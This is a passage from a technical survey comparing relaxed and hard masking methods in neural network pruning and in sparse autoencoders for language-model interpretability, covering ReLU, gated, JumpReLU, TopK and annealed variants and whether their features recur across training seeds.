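| Hard choice, straight-through | 3.75 | 74.3 | 100 |

The choice of relaxation clearly affected which features training selected, but harder masks did not reliably find more true features. LapSum's mask had no values near 0 or 1, yet it found about as many true features as the fixed version of LaPrune. The straight-through method used a hard mask throughout and found fewer than half of the true features.

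Accuracy was also a poor guide to how many true features a method found. DFTopK found far fewer than LapSum but was more accurate after rounding. A plausible reason is that LapSum chose good features but trained its classifier on a very soft mask, so the classifier was badly matched to the hard mask after rounding. Retraining the classifier on the selected features would test this.

Annealing found about half a feature more than fixed crispness, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.007), though its accuracy was one percentage point lower. Antczak and colleagues count the features found but do not examine what the missed ones have in common. Their results therefore show that some relaxations recover the planted set better, but not whether any favours a particular kind of feature.

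Annealing did not always improve results. Antczak and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate another model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The autoencoder left 34.6% of the variance unexplained with γ fixed at 0.9, and 35.9% with annealing. The annealed version reached its final crispness only after 23 of 30 epochs, which may have left it too little time to adapt. In an image-classification test with 100 classes, annealing γ to 0.8 gave 72% accuracy, but annealing it to 0.9 reduced accuracy to 1%, the same as random guessing.

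### Masks over frozen random weights

When the weights stay frozen at their random starting values, training learns only the mask. A subnetwork that performs well with these untrained weights is called a strong lottery ticket. Edge-popup, an established search method, gives each weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights up to a fixed share of the total, and trains the scores with a straight-through estimator.

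*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaces this with a relaxation. Each gate is a learned number μ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, clipped between 0 and 1. As with hard concrete gates, the penalty is the expected number of nonzero gates. After training, the method drops the noise and keeps every weight whose μ is above 0.

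On CIFAR-10, Tsayag and Lindenbaum's subnetwork of a randomly initialised Wide-ResNet50 reached 88% accuracy with 90.5% of the weights removed, while edge-popup reached the same accuracy with 50% removed. The comparison is not fully direct, because the user of edge-popup sets the sparsity in advance, whereas the sparsity of the relaxed gates results from a penalty. Tsayag and Lindenbaum did not compare which weights the two methods keep. Frozen weights would make that comparison unusually easy to interpret, because both methods could start from the same random network and later changes in the weights could not affect the result.

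### Whether the shape of the surrogate gradient matters

Straight-through methods such as edge-popup need a surrogate slope for the backward pass, and researchers have proposed many shapes for it. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024), Schoenbauer and colleagues studied networks that round their weights to a few allowed values. They proved that, with small learning rates, a large class of surrogate slopes trains the network in almost the same way as a constant slope if the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted. With the Adam optimiser, no adjustment is needed. Their experiments with a small network on handwritten digits and with ResNet-50 on ImageNet agreed with the theory.

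A similar result holds for masks. Suppose a gate is on when its score s is above 0, and the backward pass uses a positive slope h(s). In the limit of tiny steps, the score changes at the rate −h(s)·G, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. Define a new score u as the integral of 1/h from 0 to s. This score has the same sign as s and changes at the rate −G, as it would with a constant slope of 1. Since G depends only on the hard gates and the weights, the slope h and the constant slope produce the same sequence of masks if they start from corresponding scores.

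The shape can still matter through those starting scores. With the slope of a sigmoid, u = 2s + 2·sinh(s), so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 2.04 and a score of 3 to 26.0. A gate that starts at 3 needs 6 times as much accumulated gradient to switch off as one that starts at 0.5 under a constant slope, and about 13 times as much under the sigmoid slope. The sigmoid slope therefore makes gates that start far from the threshold harder to switch, which can bias the final mask towards the initial one.

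The equivalence does not hold if the surrogate slope is zero outside a window, because a gate outside that window never moves. If the slope sharpens during training, the relation between s and u changes over time, so the schedule can affect the mask even where a fixed shape would not. This fits the finding of Spallanzani and colleagues that the timing of the sharpening mattered more than its shape. The equivalence also requires a hard forward pass. Continuous sparsification uses a soft one, so the shape of the gate changes the loss itself.

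### How much masks overlap

*An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that two methods can reach the same accuracy while pruning different weights. A common measure of agreement between masks is the Jaccard similarity, the number of weights both masks keep divided by the number at least one keeps. It is 1 for identical masks and has an expected value of about (1 − s)/(1 + s) for two random masks with sparsity s, which is 0.026 at 95% sparsity.

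Several studies found large differences between methods. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) applied different pruning methods to LeNet, a small image classifier, starting from the same initial weights. The masks became less similar as pruning continued, and the resulting networks learned partly complementary solutions. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) compared methods on AlexNet, a larger classifier. The two that agreed most closely both remove whole units and differ only in whether they rank the units by L1 or L2 norm.

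*Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) compared pruning rules in dynamic sparse training, which repeatedly removes some connections and adds others. In a simple fully connected network, all the final masks shared about 23% of the retained weights. The masks overlapped less in a residual network.

One result appears to show the opposite. *Lottery Jackpots Exist in Pre-trained Models* (2021) searched for a mask over the frozen weights of a trained ResNet-50 and removed about 90% of them. The mask overlapped by more than 95% with the one from magnitude pruning, where overlap is 1 minus the number of disagreements divided by k. If k is the total number of weights, agreement about removed weights also counts, and two random masks would overlap by 82%. An overlap of 95% would then mean that the masks share about 75% of the weights they keep. This is still high agreement, and it is plausible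 for a trained network whose weights already differ widely in size.

Differences between methods are weak evidence of bias unless they exceed the differences between repeated runs of one method, which can also be large. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) pruned a network five times from the same initial weights, with different randomness in training. After the first round, which removed half of the weights, at most 10% of the weights in a layer were common to all five masks. By the third round, none were. Five random masks that each keep half of the weights would share about 3%, so the first-round overlap is above chance. The third-round result is less informative, because five random masks would also be expected to share almost no weights by then.

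The training data can also change the mask. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compared six rules for choosing which examples to label next, using the same pruning method and initialization for each. The masks were identical before the rules took effect and diverged sharply afterwards, though their overlap stayed well above chance.

None of these studies compares hard concrete gates, continuous sparsification and PILoT on the same network. Such a comparison would need several runs of each method from shared initial weights, because networks with different initial weights can learn the same unit in different positions.

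### Shuffling the mask within each layer

A difference between two masks may not affect the network's accuracy. A shuffling test checks this by keeping the number of surviving weights in each layer, choosing their positions at random, and retraining the network. If accuracy stays the same, the mask's only useful information was how many weights to keep in each layer.

In 2020, Su and colleagues applied the test in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. Shuffling hurt methods that keep weights from a partly or fully trained network, but not methods that train the pruned network from its original random weights. Random masks that kept a simple preset number of weights per layer performed as well as several methods that choose individual weights from data.

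Frankle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. They tested four methods that choose a mask before training and found that shuffling the masks left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Accuracy fell when they shuffled masks produced by magnitude pruning after training.

For methods that prune before training, low overlap between masks may therefore reflect arbitrary choices among many equally good options. Magnitude pruning after training selects positions that matter, at least in combination with the trained values stored there. Masks over frozen random weights should also fail the shuffling test, because shuffling leaves a random subnetwork with nothing trained in it. But a mask that fails the test need not be unique, since many different masks could work equally well and each still lose accuracy when shuffled.

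## Sparse autoencoders: from a smooth penalty to hard thresholds

A pruning mask removes the same weights for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) activates only a few of its many units, selected separately for each input. Researchers train SAEs on the internal activations of another model, hoping to describe those activations in terms people can read. Early SAEs made the selection with a smooth L1 penalty. Most later ones use a hard threshold or a fixed number of active units, which gives more accurate reconstructions but leaves less gradient for learning which units to use.

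### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector x of n numbers. An SAE for that layer computes

z = Wx + b, f = σ(z), x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + f_M·d_M + c

The encoder gives each of M latents a score zᵢ, and the activation function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining value fᵢ by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping the number of nonzero values small. M is usually much larger than n. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

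This design is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. It holds that a model represents many more than n concepts, each as a direction, and that any one input contains only a few of them. If so, single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but an SAE might recover the individual concepts. For example, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that plays chess and found a latent that detects a knight on f3.

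Accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the concepts. Suppose three concepts lie in one plane, with unit directions at 0°, 60° and 120°. The middle direction is the sum of the outer two, so an input containing only the middle concept has two perfect reconstructions, one using the middle latent alone and the other using the outer two together. Preferring fewer active latents correctly selects the middle latent. If the input really contained the two outer concepts, the same preference would wrongly select the middle latent.

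Sparsity also doesn't guarantee readable latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could have a direction for every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

### Soft and hard thresholds

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common activation functions from the penalties they correspond to. They start from a standard algorithm for finding a sparse description with a fixed dictionary. It sets all latents to zero, takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, and then adjusts each latent for the penalty. With a step size of 1, the gradient step gives each latent the score z = dᵢ·(x − c), which a linear encoder can compute. The adjustment replaces z with the value v ≥ 0 that minimises

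½(v − z)² + λR(v)

The result depends on the penalty R:

- With an L1 penalty, R(v) = v and the result is max(z − λ, 0). This is soft thresholding, a ReLU shifted by λ.
- With an L0 penalty, R(v) is 1 if v is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is z if z exceeds √(2λ), and 0 if it does not. This is hard thresholding, which SAE researchers call JumpReLU.
- With a limit of k nonzero latents and no other penalty, the result keeps the k largest scores, provided they are positive. This is TopK.

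An SAE replaces the fixed numbers in this single step with learned weights. A plain ReLU thresholds at 0, but the encoder's bias can subtract the same λ.

The table shows the three functions applied to the scores of three latents. The threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 for L1 and λ = 0.125 for L0.

| Score | Soft threshold | Hard threshold | TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
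| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both thresholds select the same two latents, but the soft one also subtracts 0.5 from each, a shrinkage effect also seen in the lasso. This distorts weak values most. The value 1.2 shrinks by 42% and 0.6 by 83%, so their ratio changes from 2 to 1 to 7 to 1. The L1 term in the usual training loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, shrinks the active values of a ReLU SAE in the same way.

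All three functions also exclude negative values, which is a separate design choice. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the k scores with the largest absolute values instead, so that one latent can represent two opposite concepts.

The derivation explains what each function does to a given set of scores. It does not explain how training learns which latents should be active, and there the main variants differ more:

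| Variant | Which latents are active | What limits their number | Gradient for the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | those with scores above 0 | L1 penalty | exact |
| Gated | those whose separate gate is on | L1 penalty on the gate scores | from a soft copy of the gate |
| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold | L0 penalty | surrogate, only near the threshold |
| TopK | the k highest scores for each input | fixed k | none |
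| BatchTopK | the nk highest scores in a batch of n inputs | fixed average k | none |

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The ReLU version is the only one of the five whose output is continuous in its scores. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient of its loss, so the ReLU version needs no surrogate. When a latent is active on an input, it receives gradients from both the reconstruction error and the penalty. When it is inactive, its encoder weights receive no gradient from that input. A latent that becomes inactive on every input therefore stops learning, and researchers call it dead.

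The L1 penalty can be lowered without activating fewer latents. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the length of every direction leaves x̂ unchanged but halves the penalty. To prevent this, training has to fix the length of the directions at 1 or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. An L0 penalty requires neither step, because rescaling does not change how many latents are active.

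Even without an L1 penalty, a ReLU can cause shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a latent's score may be slightly positive when its concept is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives, but it lowers every true activation by the same amount. A separate threshold can remove the false positives without changing the activations above it.

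Gao and colleagues tested how much correcting the activation sizes after training helps. For each input, they froze the set of active latents and recomputed the values that would best reconstruct the input. The values rose on average in ReLU models, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but showed no such tendency in TopK models. The correction closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the ReLU and TopK models. The rest must come from the learned directions or from which latents are active, so the smooth penalty does more damage than shrinking the activations.

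### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE separates the decision to use a latent from the estimate of its size. For a latent with encoder weights w, it computes a gate score g and a magnitude m:

g = w·x + b₁, m = eʳ(w·x) + b₂

The latent's value is max(m, 0) if g is positive, and 0 otherwise. The number r lets the two scores differ in scale.

The hard gate passes back no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with a loss of three terms: the reconstruction error of the actual output, an L1 penalty on max(g, 0), and the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs x from max(g, 0) alone. The last two terms give the gate a gradient by treating it as an ordinary ReLU latent.

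This removes the L1 penalty from the sizes but not from the selection. The gate's bias b₁, which sets how high w·x must be to switch the latent on, appears only in the two soft terms. A gated SAE therefore selects latents with a hard gate but learns that selection largely from an L1 relaxation.

In language models with up to 7 billion weights, gated SAEs in typical settings needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Each training step of a gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, so the ReLU SAEs in the comparison had 50% more latents.

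The gate is on when w·x exceeds −b₁, that is, when m exceeds b₂ − eʳb₁. A trained gated SAE is therefore equivalent to one that applies a hard threshold to m, so it may be possible to train the threshold directly.

### JumpReLU and the width of its window

*Jumping Ahead* gives each latent a learned threshold θ. The latent's value is z if z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents, so it penalizes L0 directly.

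As with any hard gate, the slope for a single input is almost always zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a small rise in θ switches the latent off for the few inputs whose scores lie just above it. The slope of this average is

(E[I | z = θ] − λ)·p(θ), where I = 2θ·d·(x − x̂)

Here p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold, and I measures how much the error would rise if the latent were switched off there. If that increase is smaller than λ, the threshold should rise.

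To estimate this slope, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define surrogate derivatives with respect to θ inside a window of width ε centred on the threshold. The derivative is −θ/ε for the latent's value and −1/ε for its contribution to the count. Together they give each input a gradient of

(I − λ)/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

Averaged over a batch, this is a standard statistical estimate of the slope above. A basic straight-through estimator, by contrast, need not approximate the gradient of any average hard loss. The encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient from the L0 penalty, so they learn only from the reconstruction error.

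Only scores inside the window can move the threshold. Suppose θ = 0.5 and 1% of a latent's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. With batches of 4,096 inputs, a window of width 0.1 contains about 20 scores per batch. A window of width 0.001 contains about one score every five batches, so updates are rare, and they are large because each score is weighted by 1/ε.

A wide window is less noisy but can put the threshold in the wrong place. For example, if a latent alone has to reproduce its input, the squared error is z² when it is off and 0 when it is on. With λ = 0.25, the best threshold is 0.5. At that threshold, each input just below it contributes a gradient of about +0.25, which lowers the threshold, and each input just above it contributes −0.25. These cancel if there are equally many inputs on each side. If the window has width 0.1 and its lower half contains twice as many inputs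 as its upper half, they cancel at a threshold of about 0.45 instead. A smooth density is nearly constant across a very narrow window, so this error disappears as ε shrinks.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several values of ε and chose 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or Gaussian one hardly changed the reconstruction error at a given sparsity. On Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and reconstructions as good as or slightly better than TopK's.

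The training method has changed little since then. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same window for the Qwen3 models. It raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 2,000 steps, while *Jumping Ahead* did so over the first 10,000. Training thus still includes a form of annealing in the strength of the penalty, although the thresholds are hard from the start.

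### TopK and BatchTopK

In TopK, Gao and colleagues keep the k highest scores for each input and set the rest to zero. This needs no penalty or threshold, so they minimise the reconstruction error alone. As with any projection onto the k largest entries, the discarded ones receive no gradient, so a latent that narrowly misses the top k learns nothing from that input, even if using it would have improved the reconstruction.

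Latents that rarely reach the top k can therefore die. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning inactive for 10 million tokens. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out responding to its own decoder direction. They also added a loss that uses the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, which gives those latents a gradient again. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

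TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the advantage grew with the number of latents. But the largest SAE still lost a good deal of information. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that uses zeroed activations as its baseline, which makes the loss look much smaller.

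A fixed k also has drawbacks. Reconstruction improved when the SAE used slightly more than k latents after training, but became much worse beyond that. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents prevented this decline, but made reconstruction at k slightly less accurate. Every token must also use exactly k latents, however simple or complex it is. Gao and colleagues suggest that limiting the average number per token would be better.

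*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) limits the average number of active latents per input to k by keeping the nk highest scores across a batch of n inputs. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with scores of 3, 2 and 1.5 for the first and 1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the second. TopK keeps two scores from each input, while BatchTopK keeps 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one.

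In BatchTopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other inputs in the batch. This would be awkward after training, so the method then switches to a fixed threshold, the average of the smallest surviving score in each training batch. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at every k tested. But when reconstructions replaced the model's activations, k = 16 was the only setting at which BatchTopK disrupted the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, with exact selection in training and a fixed threshold afterwards.

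### How much the hard versions gain

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated publicly released SAEs of three types on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE in the table has 4,096 latents, and the last column gives the share that were active at least once during the evaluation.

| Variant | Active latents per token | Squared error (× 100) | Latents ever active (%) |
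|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 79 | 3.04 | 75.9 |
| ReLU | 224 | 1.98 | 76.3 |
| JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 87.9 |
| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 100.0 |

The ReLU SAE needed about three times as many active latents as the JumpReLU SAE to reach the same error.

The results for dead latents are less consistent. With 65,536 latents and about 20 active per token, 90% of the TopK latents were active at some point, but only 22% of the JumpReLU latents were. *Jumping Ahead* reports few dead JumpReLU latents, but it counts a latent as dead only if it is active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, and its SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with roughly 500 million for the Pythia SAEs. Both differences could affect the number of dead latents, so these figures are hard to interpret without the definition and the training length.

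### Annealing the penalty from L1 towards L0

The hard variants keep activation sizes accurate but provide no gradient for selecting features. Annealing is an attempt to get both, and its simplest form is a single switch to hard selection after training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a hard threshold sometimes worked better than training with a strong penalty.

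Karvonen and colleagues sharpen the penalty during training instead. Their method, p-annealing, keeps the ReLU and uses the penalty

λ Σ fᵢᵖ

The Lp penalty is L1 at p = 1 and approaches L0 as p approaches 0. Training holds p at 1 for a while and then lowers it steadily to 0.2. Starting with a low p made training more likely to get stuck in poor local optima, because the penalty is not convex when p is below 1.

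At p = 0.2, the slope of fᵖ is 0.2 for an activation of 1, about 1.3 for 0.1 and about 8 for 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes weak activations towards zero much harder than strong ones. It still only approximates a count, since an activation of 0.01 contributes about 0.4 instead of 1.

Lowering p also changes the total penalty, so λ has to change with it. At each step the method multiplies λ by the ratio of the old sum to the new one, computed on recent batches:

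λ_new = λ_old · (Σ fᵢ^p_old) / (Σ fᵢ^p_new)

This keeps the total penalty constant across each change in p, but the pressure to shrink all the activations still weakens as p falls. Scaling all activations up by 1% raises the penalty by about p%, so for the same total penalty, this pressure is a fifth as strong at p = 0.2 as at p = 1.

On models trained to predict chess and Othello moves, p-annealing consistently outperformed a constant L1 penalty and greatly reduced shrinkage. By most measures it was about as good as a gated SAE, which requires more compute, although gated SAEs sometimes preserved the model's predictions better.

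P-annealing does not solve the problem of dead latents. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. With p-annealing alone, the share of live latents levelled off at about 73%. That left about 27% dead, compared with the roughly 20% they report for standard ReLU SAEs of this size. The comparison is approximate, but it does not suggest that annealing the penalty keeps more latents alive. A plausible reason is that the slope of fᵖ grows without limit as f approaches zero, while a ReLU latent at zero receives no gradient to bring it back.

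Brzozowski and Chung's own method keeps the penalty but forces the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal 1, the value a lone latent with no bias needs for perfect reconstruction. Combined with p-annealing, this reduced dead latents to nearly zero and improved reconstruction at most sparsity levels. The schedule for p was unchanged, which suggests that dead latents and shrinkage are largely separate problems.

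### Annealing a soft top-k

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) anneals the selection of latents. A small network predicts how many latents k̂ an input needs, and a soft top-k function gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights sum to k̂. The function comes from LapSum, one of the methods in the feature-selection comparison with LaPrune. The model multiplies each latent's activation by its weight, and a temperature α controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. Because the weights vary smoothly, the gradient reaches both the selection and the predicted count.

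As α approaches zero, the weights become nearly binary, but Stępień and colleagues found that the model can then encode information in latents with extremely small nonzero weights. With 16,384 latents, for example, a weight of 0.0005 on 16,000 of them adds only 8 to the soft count, yet all 16,000 can contribute to the reconstruction. A hard top-k removes them all. Gerlach's logic-gate construction fails in the same way.

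Lowering α further does not reliably solve this, because the soft top-k becomes numerically unstable. The method therefore ends with a hard phase, which freezes the network that predicts k̂, switches to an exact top-k, and continues training the rest so that the encoder and decoder can adapt to the removal of the small weights.

In an ablation on CLIP, a model that represents images, removing the gradual changes in α and in the target number of latents made reconstruction slightly worse. Stępień and colleagues call the benefit of annealing modest but consistent. This result covers only reconstruction, and the final hard phase may already repair much of the damage from a poor schedule.

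SoftSAE did not reconstruct language-model activations better than the hard methods. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

| Method | Variance explained, target 20 (%) | Target 40 (%) | Target 80 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 82.8 (20.0) | 85.7 (40.0) | 88.2 (80.0) |
| BatchTopK | 83.1 (19.5) | 85.7 (38.3) | 88.2 (75.6) |
| SoftSAE | 82.1 (18.0) | 84.6 (36.7) | 87.4 (74.4) |

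SoftSAE used fewer latents than its target, which accounts for part of the difference. But at a target of 80, BatchTopK explained more variance with almost the same number of latents. SoftSAE also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the others. Its main advantage is that it can learn to use more latents for complex inputs. For reconstruction alone, these results give little reason to prefer a soft selection.

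### Learning the activation function and counting softly

In the Rational SAE of Yin and colleagues, training determines whether the threshold is soft or hard. The model replaces the activation function with a ratio of two polynomials with learned coefficients and sets negative outputs to zero. All latents share the same function. Training starts from an existing SAE and keeps the number of active latents close to its original value.

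When the learned function started as a ReLU, it developed a steep rise just above zero, much like the jump in JumpReLU. For a ReLU SAE with 122 active latents per token, the squared error (× 100) fell from 2.60 to 1.69. In a control that kept the ReLU fixed but used the same training procedure, with a target number of active latents in place of an L1 penalty, the error fell only to 2.54. Removing the L1 penalty was therefore not enough, which supports the argument in *Jumping Ahead* that the shape of the ReLU is itself a cause of the problem. The control trained on only about 20 million tokens, so longer training might have narrowed the difference. The error fell much less for SAEs that already had a hard threshold, from 1.34 to 1.31 for JumpReLU and from 1.30 to 1.24 for TopK.

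Very steep functions approximated a hard threshold more closely at the start but were hard to train. The error rose early in fine-tuning and did not come back down, so Yin and colleagues began with gentler functions.

Holding the number of active latents constant requires a count with a usable gradient. Yin and colleagues first used

Σ sigmoid(aᵢ/ε), with ε = 0.001

where aᵢ is a latent's output before negative values become zero. A clearly active latent adds 1, and a clearly inactive one should add almost nothing. But when the SAE imitated a hard threshold, many inactive latents had outputs only slightly below zero. An output of −0.003 adds 0.047, so a thousand of them add 47. The soft count came out at 190 to 209 when the true number was 160. Because training was correcting an excess that did not exist, it made the SAE too sparse early on.

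They then counted how many scores lay above the point where the learned function crosses zero. This worked as long as the function had a single positive region. In one run, the function also became positive for strongly negative scores, and almost every latent was active even though the soft count still matched its target. An extra penalty on positive outputs for scores far below the crossing point prevented this.

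## Whether the activation function changes the features a sparse autoencoder finds

At the same sparsity, SAEs with hard activation functions usually have a lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs, but the error does not indicate which directions the dictionary contains. Two SAEs can reach the same error with different dictionaries, and often do even when only their random seeds differ. As with pruning masks, a difference between dictionaries learned with different activation functions is evidence of structural bias only if it exceeds the difference between seeds.

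### Matching latents across seeds

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires first pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They computed one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

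The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so a cutoff between them separates latents with close counterparts from latents that the algorithm had to pair with something unrelated. A cosine of 0.7 is also far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They varied only the starting weights, yet the two SAEs shared just 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

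Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. In one pair with low cosine similarity, the first latent responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its partner responded to punctuation marks. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

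On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. ReLU SAEs still shared more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Overlap fell with more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training.

Other studies measure agreement differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average cosine between each latent and its closest match, the fraction of latents whose closest match exceeds 0.7, and the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose. If half the latents match perfectly and the other half have a best cosine of 0.4, the average is 0.7, even though only half the latents have a close counterpart.

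Researchers also disagree about what to conclude. In a 2025 position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued that interpretability research should prioritise the consistency of SAE features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. Which response is more sensible depends partly on why the latents differ.

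### Why latents fail to recur

Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when two runs still agreed no better than random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random directions.

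Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar lag in language models. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met a strict matching criterion rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. SAEs trained on much less data often reconstructed nearly as well as those trained on 500 million tokens. Anyone who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop while the dictionary is still changing.

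Longer training cannot remove all the disagreement, because some data have no unique sparse description. Suppose part of the activations is spread evenly in every direction across a plane. Three latents at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active. Three latents at 60°, 180° and 300° do equally well. The closest directions in the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5, so a matching test would find no matches, even though both sets describe the same plane.

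*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports evidence of this kind of ambiguity across several models, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. For each latent, the researchers estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independent run. The unstable latents had little individual effect on reconstruction and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They were concentrated in lower-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs, even though the individual latents did not. In a synthetic test, SAEs recovered the planted subspace without recovering the individual features in it.

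*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that statistics from a single run can predict which of its latents will recur. Six statistics together scored 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The crowding of a latent's neighbours alone scored between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on how many seeds were used for the labels. This fits the example of the plane, where a region can be divided among several latents in many ways.

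### How an L1 penalty increases agreement

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several training objectives on eight language models, with about 60 to 64 latents active per token. They counted a latent as shared if any decoder direction in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. This rule does not use the encoder and lets several latents match the same one, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.

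Language models produce enormous activations at a few tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan therefore trained SAEs both on the ordinary activations and on activations without this dominant direction. The table gives the percentage of latents they found to be shared across seeds, both for all latents and for the 50 most important ones, meaning those whose removal most increases the language model's prediction error.

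| Model | SAE | All latents | All latents, direction removed | Top 50 | Top 50, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TopK | 46.5 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-2 | BatchTopK | 43.2 | 45.0 | 15.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 | ReLU with L1 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TopK | 58.1 | 60.7 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | BatchTopK | 61.6 | 62.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ReLU with L1 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

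Across all latents, the L1-trained ReLU SAEs scored 14 to 29 percentage points higher than the TopK SAEs on the eight models, while TopK and BatchTopK never differed by more than 5. A version of JumpReLU that periodically recalculates its thresholds from the data, instead of learning them, came within 3 points of BatchTopK on every model. The hard variants therefore scored similarly on this measure.

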